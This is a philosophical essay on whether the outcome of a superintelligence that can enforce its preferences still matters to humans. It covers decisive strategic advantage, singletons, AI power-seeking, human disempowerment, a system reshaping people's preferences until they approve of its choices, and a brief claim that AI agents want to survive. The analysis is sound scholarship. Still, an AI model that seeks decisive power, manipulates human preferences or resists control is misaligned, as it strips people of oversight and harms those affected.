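# Does the outcome of superintelligence still matter to humans if it can enforce its own preferences?

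## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Some people who write about AI expect that such a system, if anyone builds one, could get its way whatever humans did. This can make it seem that human wishes no longer count for anything, and that it no longer matters to humans which future they get. Whether that follows is partly a question about AI and partly an older question about what it takes for something to matter to someone. The five-premise argument below is a reconstruction, because the writers who come closest to making it state only one or two of its steps.

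The background comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which starts from the observation that humans owe their dominant position to a few capabilities that other animals' brains lack. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Bostrom argued that if machines came to surpass human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humans would depend on the machines in the same way. In announcing the book, the Oxford Martin School (2014) made the comparison with many animal species. Bostrom stressed that humans, unlike gorillas, get to make the first move, because they will design the first superintelligence. He asked whether they could arrange the starting conditions so as to survive what comes after.

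### What it means for a machine to prefer something

The claim that a superintelligence could enforce its preferences assumes that a machine can have preferences, which not everyone accepts. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience at Davos that AI agents had acquired a will to survive. The article says that people fear desire in a machine more than intelligence, and then asks whether a machine can want things at all.

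Writers on AI risk usually reply by defining a preference through behaviour, as a ranking of outcomes that guides what an agent does, whether or not the agent feels anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop this idea in *The Road to Wanting*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A rock that rolls downhill has no preference in this sense, but an object that kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines, and so reached the bottom every time, would begin to have one. A thermostat steers toward an outcome a little, since it holds a house between 70°F and 74°F in most weather, but it doesn't predict or learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it keeps the heater running indefinitely.

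Yudkowsky and Soares treat wanting as a matter of degree, which depends on how many kinds of obstacle a system can overcome to reach the same result. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that a digger wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. When he moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she dragged it back and inspected again, and she did this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a beaver can probably do better still, because if rotten twigs break in its paws, it can learn to look for another kind.

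The essay *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and illustrates it with a blender. Nobody would say an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to say it does.

A reader commenting on the same essay raised an objection that applies directly to the argument about superintelligence. Suppose a system wants X only in the sense that, when prompted to get X, it proposes good strategies that adapt to obstacles. Then a different prompt changes what it wants. The reader pointed out that arguments for AI risk depend on preferences humans cannot control, and a system can meet the behavioural definition without having such preferences. The objection seems right as far as it goes. The definition makes it reasonable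 to speak of a machine's preferences, but it does not settle where they come from or who can change them.

Alignment is the fit between what an AI system pursues and what its makers, or people in general, want it to pursue. These two standards can conflict, because a system could do exactly what one company wants and act against the interests of nearly everyone else. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*, a University of Texas introduction to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports their conclusion that nobody really knows how to ensure alignment. A system's preferences could also match human preferences by coincidence, without depending on them, and the system would then keep those preferences after humans changed their minds.

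### Having power and using it

Decisive power is the ability to bring about whichever outcome one prefers, whatever others do. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), members of an online reading group on his book looked for historical cases. One proposed the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men, and others answered that imported disease and large numbers of local allies had contributed much to the victory. The same member suggested the American atomic monopoly of 1945. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had already lost far more to the German invasion than a few bombs could have destroyed. Even in hindsight, informed people disagree about who has had such an advantage.

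Who controls the superintelligence also matters. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first state or company with a superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think automated AI research would widen its lead until it could build weapons that let it disarm its rivals easily, and they assume the operators would stay in control of the machine. Adherents of the extinction doctrine agree about the pace and the power but expect the operators to lose control. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over a great deal of work without overturning the existing order. The argument that human preferences no longer count needs something close to the extinction doctrine's view of control, because if the operators keep control, the preferences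 of at least some humans count more than ever.

A decisive lead may turn into a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a sufficiently powerful machine would all be singletons. Bostrom would also count all advanced individuals together as a singleton if they came to share basically the same values, so several superintelligences with common aims could form one.

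He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will end up in a singleton, and he allowed that one might last for ever. But he did not think the concept settles how people would live under it. Singletons could be good, bad or neutral. The inhabitants or their elected representatives might decide its goals. A machine singleton could keep to a few background tasks, such as guaranteeing security, and people would hardly notice it in daily life. Sebastian Hagen, another member of the reading group, argued more generally that how much a singleton uses its power to control any part of the world is independent of its having that power. An argument that infers what will happen from what a superintelligence could do therefore needs a separate premise about how it would use its power.

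### The derivation

With these notions in place, the argument can take the form of a numbered derivation.

1. Power premise: once it exists, a superintelligence, or several acting together, can bring about what it prefers whatever humans do.
2. Use premise: it has a definite preference on everything humans care about, and acts on it.
3. Independence premise: what it prefers does not depend on what humans prefer.
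4. Inevitability premise: humans cannot affect whether a superintelligence comes into existence, or which one does.
5. Intermediate conclusion, from 1 to 4: human preferences make no difference to the outcome.
6. Relevance premise: if human preferences cannot change an outcome, the outcome does not matter to humans.
7. Conclusion, from 5 and 6: the outcome does not matter to humans.

The derivation of line 5 is easier to check in notation. Let *h* be what humans prefer and what they do about it, *b* the superintelligence that comes to exist, *m* its preferences, and *o* the outcome. Power and Use together give *o* = top(*m*), where top(*m*) is the possible outcome the system ranks first. Independence makes *m* a function of *b* alone, so *m* = *m*(*b*). Inevitability fixes *b* at some value *b*₀ that is the same for every *h*. Substituting gives *o* = top(*m*(*b*₀)), which does not depend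 on *h*. The outcome would therefore have been the same if humans had wanted something else and acted on it.

Independence has to mean that a given system's preferences do not vary with human ones. Choosing between two systems with different fixed preferences does not violate it, so the derivation needs Inevitability to rule that choice out. The derivation also assumes that a superintelligence arrives. If none were possible, it would be trivially true that humans could not affect whether one came to exist, yet they would go on shaping the future as they do now.

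Line 5 depends on all four premises above it. Suppose a lake may or may not survive, and the people who live around it want to keep it.

- Without Power, a superintelligence may want to drain the lake and try to, while the residents keep shutting off the pumps.
- Without Use, it could do as it liked with the lake but has no preference about lakes, so the residents' wishes decide.
- Without Independence, nothing could stop it, and what it ranks first is whatever the residents rank first.
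- Without Inevitability, there are two possible systems, one bound to drain the lake and one bound to preserve it, and people choose which to build, or build neither.

In each of these cases, the other three premises hold and the residents' preferences still make a difference, so line 5 does not follow from any three of the premises. The cases don't show whether any of the four is false. That depends on what superintelligences would be like and on what people can do beforehand.

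Relevance is a claim about what it means for an outcome to matter to someone, so no fact about machines could establish it. Anyone who rejects it can accept line 5 and go no further. On that view, humans have no say in the outcome but may still have a great deal at stake in it.

Most people who accept something like line 5 draw a different conclusion. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) is also set out in numbered steps. Its steps are that AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions, that people will hand most decisions to them, that the systems will often be able to take further decisions that nobody meant to hand over, and that humans will therefore lose control of the future. The last step is that a future outside human control will be bad according to human values. This would be an odd reason for alarm if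 the outcome no longer mattered to the people who hold those values. AI Impacts also records a counterargument that people do not generally lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many decisions in carrying out their will. In the terms used here, such software fails Independence, since its decisions follow its owners' wishes.

Some evidence suggests that people tend to leave premises like Relevance unstated. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, with the reasoning behind them, from interviews about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. For 76% of the conclusions, the reasoning included at least one premise that the speaker had not stated. Speakers left about 43% of their premises about what is valuable unstated, against about 5% of their forecasts. The method has an obvious weakness,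 because the researchers filled the gaps by assuming that each speaker meant to be coherent, and a charitable listener can always find a missing premise. They also did not find anyone defending Relevance. In one of their comparisons, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about forecasts and causes. LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while Yampolskiy thinks lasting control of a superintelligence is impossible.

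### Three uses of the argument

People could use this reasoning to justify resignation, to argue against racing to build a superintelligence, or to argue against planning for what comes after it. Only the argument against racing has clear published defenders, and they use part of the reasoning and reject the rest.

Yudkowsky and Soares state the argument most plainly on their book's website, in answer to the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* They say that current techniques do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend, so it makes no difference whether well-meaning or malicious people build the first superintelligence. Yampolskiy makes the same argument about rival countries in an interview summarised in the forum post *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, though he limits the claim to "uncontrolled Superintelligence".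 This reasoning includes Power, Use and a narrow version of Independence, in which the machine's preferences do not follow its builders' wishes. It excludes Relevance, because the reason not to race is that everyone would die. Yudkowsky and Soares reject Inevitability outright and think that stopping might not even be very hard.

Resignation is the attitude that nothing humans want counts any more. Its practical form, giving up on influencing the outcome, requires only the premises for line 5. Its deeper form, ceasing to care, also requires Relevance. Neither form has a clear published defender. Resignation appears mainly in warnings against it. For example, the notes to a Clearer Thinking podcast interview with Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, include the question of whether resignation is itself part of the danger.

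The case against planning is that if a superintelligence will do as it prefers anyway, there is no point in working out which future humans should want or in trying to give it the right aims. No clear published defender of this argument turned up either. The closest is a reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which says that if a system really surpasses human understanding, then by definition no cleverness in designing its goals will stop it from doing what it wants. Another reader replied that the point of such design is to make the system *want* to let humans turn it off. This second reader accepts Power in full but denies Independence. The objection does not answer that reply, because influencing what a system wants is different from limiting what it can do.

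Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* draws the opposite lesson about planning. It criticizes people who dismiss alignment because they expect AI to be just another technology, yet insist on winning the race to build it. If AI is just another technology, a country that falls behind can copy it and catch up, as with electricity or cars. Builders have the most reason to worry about alignment in the scenarios where being first would be decisive.

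## Having something at stake and having a say

The Relevance premise is that an outcome does not matter to humans if their preferences cannot change it. This merges a person's stake in the outcome with their say in it, which often go together in ordinary life. A person's stake is how much better or worse the possible outcomes are for them, whether or not they can affect those outcomes. Their say is how much their preferences or actions can change which outcome happens.

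Suppose each possible outcome *o* has a value *v*(*o*) for humans. Humans' stake is the difference between the highest and lowest of these values. Their say is the largest amount of probability they can shift from some outcomes to others by wanting or doing something different.

Suppose that extinction is worth 0 to humans, survival under AI rule 40 and flourishing 100, and that their respective probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 whatever humans do. These figures are invented. Humans then have a say of zero and a stake of 100. Suppose instead that one decision people make before the system exists, perhaps about how to train it, would move 0.1 of probability from extinction to flourishing.

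| Outcome | Value to humans | Probability without the decision | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Survival under AI rule | 40 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Flourishing | 100 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Expected value | | 32 | 42 |

The decision is worth 10, which is 0.1 times the 100 points between extinction and flourishing. A decision is worth at most the say times the stake, so a say is worth nothing to people who have no stake. But people can have a stake without a say, because the stake depends only on the values of the outcomes. Humans would have no stake only if extinction, AI rule and flourishing were equally good for them, and a machine's power is no evidence of that.

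A patient under general anaesthetic has no say in how her operation goes, though her life may be at stake. An hour earlier, she could have refused the operation or asked for another surgeon. If Relevance were true, the result would stop mattering to her when she lost consciousness and start mattering again when she woke. In one sense it may stop, since perhaps an unconscious person doesn't care about anything. But her husband in the waiting room is awake and cares about almost nothing except the result, even though he can do no more about the operation than she can.

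People can still have something at stake when a superintelligence has already settled the outcome. A patient whose biopsy result is in a sealed envelope can't change what the letter says, but it matters to her a great deal whether the tumour is malignant. Even if only one outcome is now possible, the gap between best and worst remains, because it depends on which outcomes are open as far as people know and what they would lose or gain if one rather than another turned out to be real.

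A defender of Relevance could weaken the claim by using "matter" to mean only that people have a reason to try to influence something. Relevance would then be true, since nobody has a reason to try what cannot work. But the argument's conclusion would only be that humans have no reason to try to influence the outcome, which adds very little to line 5. It wouldn't even follow that the outcome is of no practical interest, because people can prepare for things they can't change, as they do when they take umbrellas in case of rain.

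### How far the outcomes could differ

The possible outcomes of an uncontrolled superintelligence differ much more than those of an election or even most wars could. Everyone might die. People might survive as dependants, in anything from comfortable lives in a world they no longer run to something like life in a poor zoo, and some of the 60 points between that and flourishing may represent the freedom people lose even under a kind ruler. The system's preferences might also happen to roughly match people's, in which case people would flourish without having had any influence on it. A system with decisive power could also cause prolonged suffering, if keeping people alive in misery served some other aim.

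Suffering of that kind would be worse than extinction. If its value is −100, the stake rises from 100 to 200, even if the chance of it is small. Moving 0.02 of probability from extinction to such suffering would lower the expected value only from 32 to 30. The stake measures how far apart the outcomes are, so their probabilities have to be judged separately. A more capable system can generally make things go better or worse by a wider margin, so the power that would leave humans without a say is also a reason to expect a large stake.

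Grilo (2023), in *Are we confident that superintelligent artificial intelligence disempowering humans would be bad?*, questioned whether the loss of human control would be bad. He suggested that the rise of humans has been good for the universe even though it disempowered other animals, and that more intelligent agents might do better still. He thought that even a universe full of paperclips could plausibly be good if the AI enjoyed making them. Another participant in the discussion called this a "niche and extreme flavor of utilitarianism". Grilo also quoted Nate Soares, who would count a future of strange minds having their own strange sort of fun as a win but expects AIs to make the future "bleak and desolate".

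Their disagreement is mostly about how good the future would be from an impartial point of view. The Relevance premise is about how much outcomes are worth to humans, which can be completely different. If Grilo's happy paperclip maker killed everyone, the outcome could score highly on his scale but would still score 0 on the scale in the table.

### Wishing for what one cannot choose

In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished wishing from deliberate choice. He said people can wish for impossible things, such as immortality, but can't choose them. They can also wish for things they could never bring about themselves, such as a particular athlete's victory, but they choose only what they think their own efforts could achieve. He added that wishing is more about ends and choosing is about the means, so people wish to be healthy and choose the actions that will make them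 so. In his view, people wish to be happy but can't properly be said to choose it.

If line 5 of the argument is true, humans can no longer choose the outcome, but they can still wish for one. Relevance implies that this wish is empty. It would be odd, though, to say that only what people can choose matters to them. On Aristotle's account, people wish for a happy life but don't choose it, so a happy life would not matter to them.

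An athlete's victory is perhaps too slight to settle the question, since the spectator's life goes on much as before. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, offers a weightier case. He asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal span but know that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would feel profound dismay, even though they won't be there and their lives won't be shortened. He infers that things people will never experience can matter to them. One objection is that perhaps only the dismay matters, since people do experience that. Scheffler replies that if the destruction didn't matter to them, they would have nothing to be dismayed about.

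People have no say after they die, but they can take some steps beforehand. Scheffler mentions wills and bequests, which people value because these seem to extend their agency beyond death. Apart from such steps, he says, they can only hope that the things they care about will survive.

Scheffler's account of valuing also suggests that people can care about something even if they can never act for it. This bears on a possible defence of Relevance, which holds that caring involves being ready to act and that this readiness is empty if it can never lead to action. Scheffler does include such a readiness, since he thinks valuing something normally involves believing that it is valuable, being liable to certain emotions about it, and being disposed to treat facts about it as reasons for action when the occasion arises. But a disposition can exist even if the occasion never arises, as a glass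 is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Scheffler also finds part of the poignancy of one's own death in the thought that one will no longer be able to look after the things one values, and this thought would not be poignant if those things stopped mattering at the same moment.

He also argues that the doomsday would weaken people's reasons for much of what they do now. Cancer research may produce a cure only far in the future, and most of its value comes from helping people over a long period. The same is true of much political activism and many efforts to build institutions. In a second version of the case, nobody dies early, but people stop having children. Pomona College's notes on the lectures quote his conclusion that the imminent disappearance of humanity would threaten people's ability to find other things important far more than the prospect of their own deaths does. If he is right,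 an outcome people cannot change can affect how much they care about the things they can change.

*Death and the Afterlife*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book that contains the lectures, reports two objections. The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks that people facing extinction would at first be disoriented but ought in time to "snap out of it", because they could still create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other. Harry Frankfurt suggests that people may want the species to continue simply because natural selection gave them that desire. Wolf's objection is plausible, and it weakens Scheffler's claim about present projects. It doesn't help Relevance, because she can hold this view and still think extinction terrible. Frankfurt's objection explains where the desire comes from, but people's concern for their own children presumably comes from natural selection too.

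A more serious weakness is that Scheffler's evidence, as he admits, consists of conjectures about how people would react. When he writes "we", he means himself and whoever shares his attitudes. This would be weak evidence for a general theory of human motivation, but it is strong evidence against Relevance, which covers every human and every outcome. A few people to whom an unchangeable outcome matters are enough to refute it, and a defender then has to say that these people are mistaken.

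### The Stoic defence

The Stoics gave a reason for thinking that having something at stake depends on having a say. In *The Handbook (Encheiridion) of Epictetus*, Epictetus divided everything into what is up to us (opinion, desire and aversion) and what isn't (the body, property and reputation). He advised that when something troubling concerns what is outside our control, we should be ready to say that it is nothing to us. He applied this to the future, which he said "can by no means be either good or bad" because it isn't in our control.

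He reasoned that whoever can give or take away what a person wants is that person's master, so to be free, a person must want nothing that depends on others. A superintelligence with decisive power would make this advice look better than it ever has. It would be the master of anyone who wanted something it could withhold, but not of people who wanted only to judge and act well, at least as long as it left their minds alone.

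Epictetus's argument is the best defence of Relevance, because it doesn't confuse having something at stake with having a say. He would change the table to give extinction, AI rule and flourishing the same value. The stake would then be zero because of how he values the outcomes, not because of the arithmetic.

But the defence applies to far too much. Epictetus told people who kiss a child to remind themselves that the child is human, so that they won't be disturbed if it dies. On his view, wars, plagues and the deaths of children are nothing to us whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence, so the first four premises of the argument make almost no difference. Someone who thinks that the future matters now, and that a superintelligence would make it stop mattering, can't appeal to him.

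Other Stoic texts also support Relevance less than the *Handbook* does. In the discourse *Of indifference*, on the Perseus site, Epictetus approvingly quotes the earlier Stoic Chrysippus, who said that as long as the future was uncertain, he would hold to whatever best preserved what is in accordance with nature. He would move towards illness only if he knew he was fated to be ill, just as a foot would go into the mud if it had intelligence. People who know the probabilities in the table don't know which outcome is coming, so by this rule they should go on preferring flourishing.

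Accepting fate willingly also made sense to the Stoics because they believed fate was good. According to a note in the *Handbook*, Epictetus held that nature is God and the whole of a divinely ordered universe, and that people should align their wills with that order. A superintelligence would impose whatever it happened to prefer, so the Stoic reason for welcoming fate doesn't apply to it.

Vogt, in *Taking the Same Things Seriously and Not Seriously*, defends a more moderate Stoicism, which she finds in the early Stoics. They held that only virtue, or perfect reasoning, is good, but that life and health still have value, and death and illness have disvalue. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Stoics thought people may rationally prefer health, education and wealth. Vogt quotes an ancient summary that distinguishes two senses of "indifferent". Health is indifferent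 in the sense that a person can live well without it. Whether the number of hairs on one's head is odd or even is indifferent in a much stronger sense, since nobody has a reason to pursue either. Relevance would make the survival of humanity indifferent in this stronger sense.

Vogt thinks the Stoics' claim that people can do without valuable things is fairly modest. A parent who loses her job and her health can usually find another way to live well, though it won't be the life she hoped for. The Stoics allowed that in some extreme cases no good life remains, and they thought a wise person might then reasonably end their life. This suggests they would have seen large differences among the possible outcomes of superintelligence. People who live comfortably but depend on a superintelligence can still look for another way to live well, while people in unending misery may not be able to, and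 extinction would leave nobody to try.

She also suspects that it is false to say that health is not up to us, since hygiene and medicine improve people's chances even though some still fall ill. The outcome of superintelligence may well be up to us in the same way, but that is an objection to Inevitability rather than Relevance, which is only about outcomes that no preference can change.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1958) rejects the Stoic advice as an account of freedom. He compares it to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off and then training oneself not to want anything that requires a leg. He calls this a sublime form of sour grapes, although he grants that self-denial can bring serenity and spiritual strength. That concession seems right for superintelligence too, since a person who can do nothing about it may sleep better for not dwelling on it. Vogt distinguishes therapy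 that gives people truer beliefs from therapy that helps them get through life. The advice could work very well as the second kind without making the outcome any better or worse.

### When people's preferences change to fit the outcome

Berlin then considers a tyrant who conditions his subjects until they lose their original wishes and embrace the life he has designed for them. Berlin thinks this is the opposite of political freedom, although the tyrant would have freed them if freedom were the ability to do what one wishes. A superintelligence might do this far more thoroughly than any government. For example, it might drain a lake that the residents wanted to keep, then change the residents until they are glad the lake is gone.

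Their preferences now match the outcome perfectly, but they had no say in it. If the system had flooded the valley instead, it could have made them glad of that. It is harder to decide whether they still have anything at stake, because by their new standards they have lost nothing.

Philosophers discuss a milder form of this called adaptive preferences, which people adjust to what they can get. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes Jon Elster's 1983 account, in which a fox who can't reach some grapes tells himself that they are sour and no longer wants them. Elster thinks this happens unconsciously, in response to the pain of wanting something out of reach, unlike a Stoic's deliberate self-training. The lake's residents are a different case, because another agent has changed them to suit its own plans.

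Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. One of her examples is Vasanti, who stayed in an abusive marriage for years before she left and came to see things differently. An observer who had relied on her earlier acceptance of the marriage would have underestimated the harm. Nussbaum's book chapter of the same title opens with a woman's recollection of a doctor who was upset by the unsanitary conditions in the women's quarters and assumed they caused the women constant pain. The woman says they didn't, because neglect does not seem unjust to people with low self-regard.

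These cases show that people may fail to object to something that is bad for them. With a superintelligence the problem is worse, because people's approval might carry no information about whether the outcome is good for them. Let *G* be the claim that the outcome is good for people and *A* the fact that they approve of it. If the system would make them approve whether or not *G* is true, then P(*A* | *G*) = P(*A* | not *G*) = 1, and by Bayes' theorem P(*G* | *A*) = P(*G*). Someone who thought there was a 0.3 chance that draining the lake would be good for the residents should still put the chance at 0.3 after every resident has praised the result.

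Approval can lose some of its value as evidence even if nobody intends it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which junior radiologists learn from an AI system's annotations while their seniors lose skills they no longer practise. The doctors confirm the system's suggestions, and the system learns from the confirmations. Their agreement is then weaker evidence that the diagnoses are correct, because the system has helped to form their judgement.

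Some people hold that a person's life going well just means that they get what they want. On this view, satisfied preferences make an outcome good, rather than approval being evidence that it is good. People who hold this view would have to accept that removing someone's desire for food could be as good for that person as feeding them. A more careful version counts only the preferences people would have if they were well informed and had reflected on how they came to have them. This handles the case of the fox, who would want the grapes again if he learned that they were sweet, and perhaps Vasanti's case too. It doesn't clearly handle the case of the lake, because a system that could change what the residents want could also change how they reflect, so that they would be grateful for the change even after hearing the whole story.

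One remedy is to rely on judgements the system hasn't shaped, such as those the residents made before it changed them. But earlier preferences aren't right just because they came first. People's preferences also change through education, friendship and growing up, sometimes for the better. A change isn't necessarily bad for anyone because a superintelligence caused it, but the residents' contentment can't settle whether it was bad for them. To judge that, one has to look at the lives they now lead.

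Nussbaum's own approach does this. She proposes a list of central human capabilities, and to limit paternalism she makes the political goal that people have these capabilities, whether or not they use them. By that measure, residents lose nothing by never swimming in a lake they have, but they do lose something if the lake is gone and they could not get it back if they came to want it, however content they are. Nussbaum also counts choice itself as a good, so on her view having no say would be one way the outcome could be worse for humans, and losing it would add to what they have at stake.

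## What it takes to enforce a preference whatever others do

The Power premise is that a superintelligence can get what it prefers whatever humans do. This condition is demanding. People often get what they want because nobody objects or because they correctly guess how others will react, but neither would be enough to meet it.

### Forcing, blocking and others going along

Suppose a superintelligence wants to drain the lake. It can pump the water out, divert the river that feeds the lake, divide its effort between the two, or leave the lake alone. The residents have enough people to guard the pumps or the river, but not both.

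| AI's action | Nobody interferes | Residents guard the pumps | Residents guard the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the lake alone | full | full | full |
| Pump | drained | full | drained |
| Divert the river | drained | drained | full |
| Divide its effort | drained | half full | half full |

An agent can force an outcome if at least one of its actions leads to that outcome in every column. The AI can force the lake to stay full by leaving it alone. An agent can block an outcome if at least one of its actions prevents that outcome in every column. The AI can block a full lake by dividing its effort, although the residents then determine whether the lake ends up drained or half full. It can't force a drained lake. Three of its actions drain the lake if nobody interferes, but the residents can stop each of them, so someone who later found the lake dry couldn't tell how much power the AI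 had.

The outcome also depends on whether either side can see the other's choice before acting. If the AI can see where the guards are, it can drain the lake every time. If the residents can see the AI's choice first, they can always save at least half the water. If neither side can see the other's choice, the residents can toss a coin to decide what to guard. Pumping and diverting then each have a 0.5 chance of draining the lake, and dividing the effort has none. As long as the AI can't predict, see or influence the coin, more intelligence won't raise its chance above 0.5 with the actions in the table.

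By tossing a coin of its own between pumping and diverting, the AI can also make sure that its chance never falls below 0.5. This suggests a measure of power. Let *g*(*o*) be the highest probability of outcome *o* that an agent can guarantee:

*g*(*o*) = max over *s* of min over *h* of P(*o* | *s*, *h*)

Here *s* ranges over the agent's strategies, including randomized ones, and *h* over everything others might do. In the table, *g* is 1 for a full lake, 0.5 for a drained one and 0 for a half-full one. The Power premise requires *g* to be 1 for whichever outcome the superintelligence ranks first. Since nobody knows which outcome that will be, a defender of the premise has to show that *g* would be close to 1 for nearly all outcomes, which amounts to decisive power.

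Greater intelligence could raise *g* by helping the AI predict what the residents will do. It could also help the AI find actions that nobody included in the table, such as digging a tunnel that drains the lake from below, where no guard can reach. Limits on prediction would not prevent the AI from doing this.

### Why power over agreeable people is cheap

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formally defines power in a way that leaves open how other people would react. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events. Each strategy the agent could follow gives a probability distribution over final outcomes, and the agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of these distributions. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1.

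Tarsney points out that several agents can have absolute power at once. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would accept any topping another friend suggested. Each friend could then get any pizza, given how the others would actually behave. Tarsney suggests that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer to each other. A superintelligence could therefore have absolute power in his sense just because people habitually did what it suggested, and it would lose that power if they changed their minds.

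The Power premise needs something stricter, and the economist Kenneth Arrow's concept of a dictator gives an exact version of it. In Arrow's theory of social choice, a rule takes everyone's rankings of some options and produces one ranking for society. A person is a dictator under that rule if, whenever they strictly prefer *x* to *y*, society ranks *x* above *y*, for every pair of options and every combination of preferences that the others might have. None of the friends is a dictator, because if two of them insisted on different toppings, they couldn't both win. There can be at most one dictator for the same reason. (When a dictator is indifferent between two options, other people's preferences may still decide.)

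A superintelligence that satisfied the Power premise would be like Arrow's dictator, but its position would be much harder to achieve. Arrow's dictator wins because the rule makes the dictator's preferences the group's, and other people can only submit different rankings. A superintelligence would have to win against people who could also lie, hide, cut cables and make mistakes nobody foresaw.

Tarsney also shows that power short of this can be hard to compare. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others with 1/5 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is equally happy with the other two would prefer the first position, where it can avoid the dreaded outcome for certain instead of with probability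 4/5. An agent that wants only one of the three would prefer the second, which gives it a 3/5 chance instead of 1/2. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can reliably predict which one an agent with unknown goals would choose. So it may make no sense to ask whether a system that is better at blocking outcomes is more powerful than people who are better at forcing them.

The difficulty does not arise with absolute power, which is at least as good as any other position for any agent that maximises expected utility. Tarsney thinks that absolute power is probably unattainable, but that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive and that an agent might run large risks to get it. This is a reason to expect some systems to try for decisive power, though it does not show that they would succeed.

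### Power to do things and power over people

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes between two kinds of power. Power over people is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power to do things is the ability to carry out a wide range of actions, which money and technology increase. Bales argues that people confuse the two when they infer that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it and any power one party gains, another loses. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that it helps with almost any goal, which is a reason to expect them to seek power to do things. One party can gain that kind of power without another losing any. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the people she cures can also do more than they could before.

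Bales then asks what would have to be true for AI power to disempower humans anyway. He distinguishes three ways in which people could lose:

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit has power over the players but doesn't dominate them.
- Incapacitation: people can no longer get food and shelter, form relationships and build good lives.
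- Disenfranchisement: humans no longer influence the shape of civilisation.

AI systems might seek power over people in order to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales says this motive requires a fairly delicate balance of abilities, which he calls a Goldilocks zone. A weak system couldn't control people, while a very strong one would do the work better itself and would have little to fear from them. The motive leads most directly to domination if force works better than trade. Among nations it often doesn't, because even the winner of a war suffers losses.

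AI systems could also disempower people without giving them orders, by taking the land, energy and materials that people need. This route depends on what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, rather than on a Goldilocks zone. Such goals cover long periods and large scales, and more resources always help to achieve them. A trading system needs very little to give advice on one trade within the next minute, but it could use almost anything if its goal were to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how.

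Many of these conditions concern what an AI system would want, so they bear more on the Use premise than on Power. A superintelligence would probably be well above the Goldilocks zone and have no interest in making the residents dig. It would then have one less motive for controlling them, but it would be just as able to drain their lake.

In one of Bales's cases, humans keep weapons destructive enough, and secure enough against a first attack, that taking Earth isn't worth the risk for AI systems. The AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy instead. Humans are disenfranchised on the largest scale, but they still govern their own society and can live good lives in it. The Power premise is then true of the rest of the galaxy but false of Earth. A claim about decisive power therefore has to specify which outcomes it covers, and the argument needs it to cover everything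 that humans care about.

Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one accepts Bostrom and Yudkowsky's assumptions about capability, goals and the pursuit of power. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

### The case that a superintelligence would get there

Bostrom's comparison with gorillas supports the idea that a large enough advantage in intelligence eventually becomes an advantage in everything else. Speed is the other main consideration. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a cycle in which AI systems help to design better AI systems, chips and ways of making chips. They think AI coding agents already do so much AI engineering that this is arguably an early stage of the cycle. They also quote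 William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who consider a century of technological progress in a decade likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. A system leading this process could face opponents whose equipment was effectively decades out of date. It could also copy itself until it outnumbered them.

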